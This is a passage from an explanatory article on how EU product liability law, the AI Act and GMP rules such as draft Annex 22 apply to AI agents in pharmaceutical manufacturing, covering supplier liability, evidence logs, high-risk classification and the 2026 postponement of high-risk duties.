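If a court did accept the claim, the supplier could not easily use the model's unpredictability as a defence. Under the directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. A product also stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it. Even if Matthias's argument about moral responsibility is right, a manufacturer cannot escape liability under EU law by showing that it could not foresee what its software would do.

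To recover the cost of a recall from the supplier, the contractor has to rely on its contract or on other national law, because the directive compensates only natural persons and purely financial losses do not trigger liability under it. Companies can divide the cost among themselves by contract, but they cannot exclude or limit their liability to injured people (Product Law Perspective, 2026).

Courts can also order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and may presume a defect if it refuses. A detailed log could therefore help the patient's case, for instance by showing that managers ignored three drift alarms. That gives firms a reason to record less, but a drug maker would be worse off without the log, because it could not show inspectors what happened or find the other affected batches.

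### What the AI Act asks of manufacturing agents

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. These duties include risk management, logging and human oversight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. According to the National Law Review, the amendment postponed the duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

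Drug manufacturing is not one of the Act's high-risk areas, so an agent that triages deviations, proposes CAPAs or adjusts a dryer will usually fall outside the high-risk rules, and the postponement will not affect it. But classification depends mainly on what the system is used for. If a plant also used the agent to score operators and assign shifts from the same deviation records, the agent could count as a high-risk employment system.

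If an agent performs a safety function in a machine, such as stopping a tablet press when someone opens a guard, the firm would look mainly to the EU's machinery rules. The July amendment moved machinery to the part of the Act that leaves the detailed requirements to sector law, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains.

The Act also applies to companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based (amended text, Osborne Clarke, 2026). These suppliers must document their models and give information to companies that build systems on them. That can help a drug firm assess a model, but it does not guarantee advance notice of every update, so the firm still needs to require such notice in its contract.

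A firm must still comply with GMP when it uses an agent that falls outside the AI Act's high-risk rules. If the EU adopted the 2025 draft of Annex 22 unchanged, a firm could not use a language model to close deviations that directly affect product quality, even though the AI Act would impose few duties on that use.
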